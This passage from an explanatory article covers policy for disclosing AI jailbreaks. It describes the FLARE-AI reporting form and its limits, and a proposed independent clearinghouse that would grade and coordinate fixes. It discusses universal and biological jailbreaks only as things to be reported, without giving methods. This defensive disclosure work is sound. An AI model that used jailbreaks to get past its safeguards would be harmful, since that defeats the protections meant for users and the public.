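- **Malicious use.** Could someone with bad intentions exploit it?
- **Illegal images.** Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If so, the tool directs the person to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material.

On FLARE-AI's form, earlier answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a full report can have up to 30. The 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues reviewed had between 7 and 53. FLARE-AI then creates a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, databases and coordinators to send it to. People can stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 systems allowed. They can also download the report and send it themselves, and by default FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy.

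Gleave and Barton-Cooper say FLARE-AI sends reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. This is a realistic plan because two of the tool's designers work at CERT, but the tool was less complete than that description when it launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues called it a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to answering the reports.

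Longpre and colleagues watched security researchers report real flaws with early versions of the form and improved it in response. They haven't yet tested whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. They also warn that attackers could target a system that collects unpatched flaws, and that small developers may lack the resources to connect to it. FLARE-AI also can't solve Barton-Cooper's problem with xAI if the company still doesn't reply.

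### An independent clearinghouse

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want a new organisation to handle reports after researchers submit them. Their proposed clearinghouse would have four jobs:

- **Receive reports.** It would accept them all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are.
- **Grade them.** It would apply one severity scale to every company and ask outside specialists to check whether dangerous answers were correct.
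- **Coordinate repairs.** It would alert all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give developers a limited period to act before publication.
- **Publish and pay.** It would credit and reward the finder, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

Longpre and Appel proposed a similar Disclosure Coordination Center in 2025. It would also alert companies that supply data, host models or build apps on them, set the delay before publication, and consider requests to extend that delay. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, likewise treats universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

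Developers now grade reports about their own products, which is one of the worst features of the current system. A clearinghouse would fix this and produce the statistics that bounties usually lack. If one company repaired severe jailbreaks in two weeks and another took a year, customers could see the difference without learning how the jailbreaks worked.

A clearinghouse that grades biological jailbreaks would be harder to run than FLARE-AI because it would need scarce experts and have to store dangerous material securely, whereas FLARE-AI can leave the report with the person who wrote it. CERT/CC's limited capacity suggests staffing alone could be a serious problem. Gleave and Barton-Cooper also want the developers to fund the rewards, so the clearinghouse could come to depend on the companies it grades unless they paid into a fund they couldn't easily withdraw from.

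They therefore ask each developer to immediately publish its criteria for severe jailbreaks and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Developers could do this without waiting for a clearinghouse, but a company that benefits from judging the severity of its own flaws has little reason to go first.
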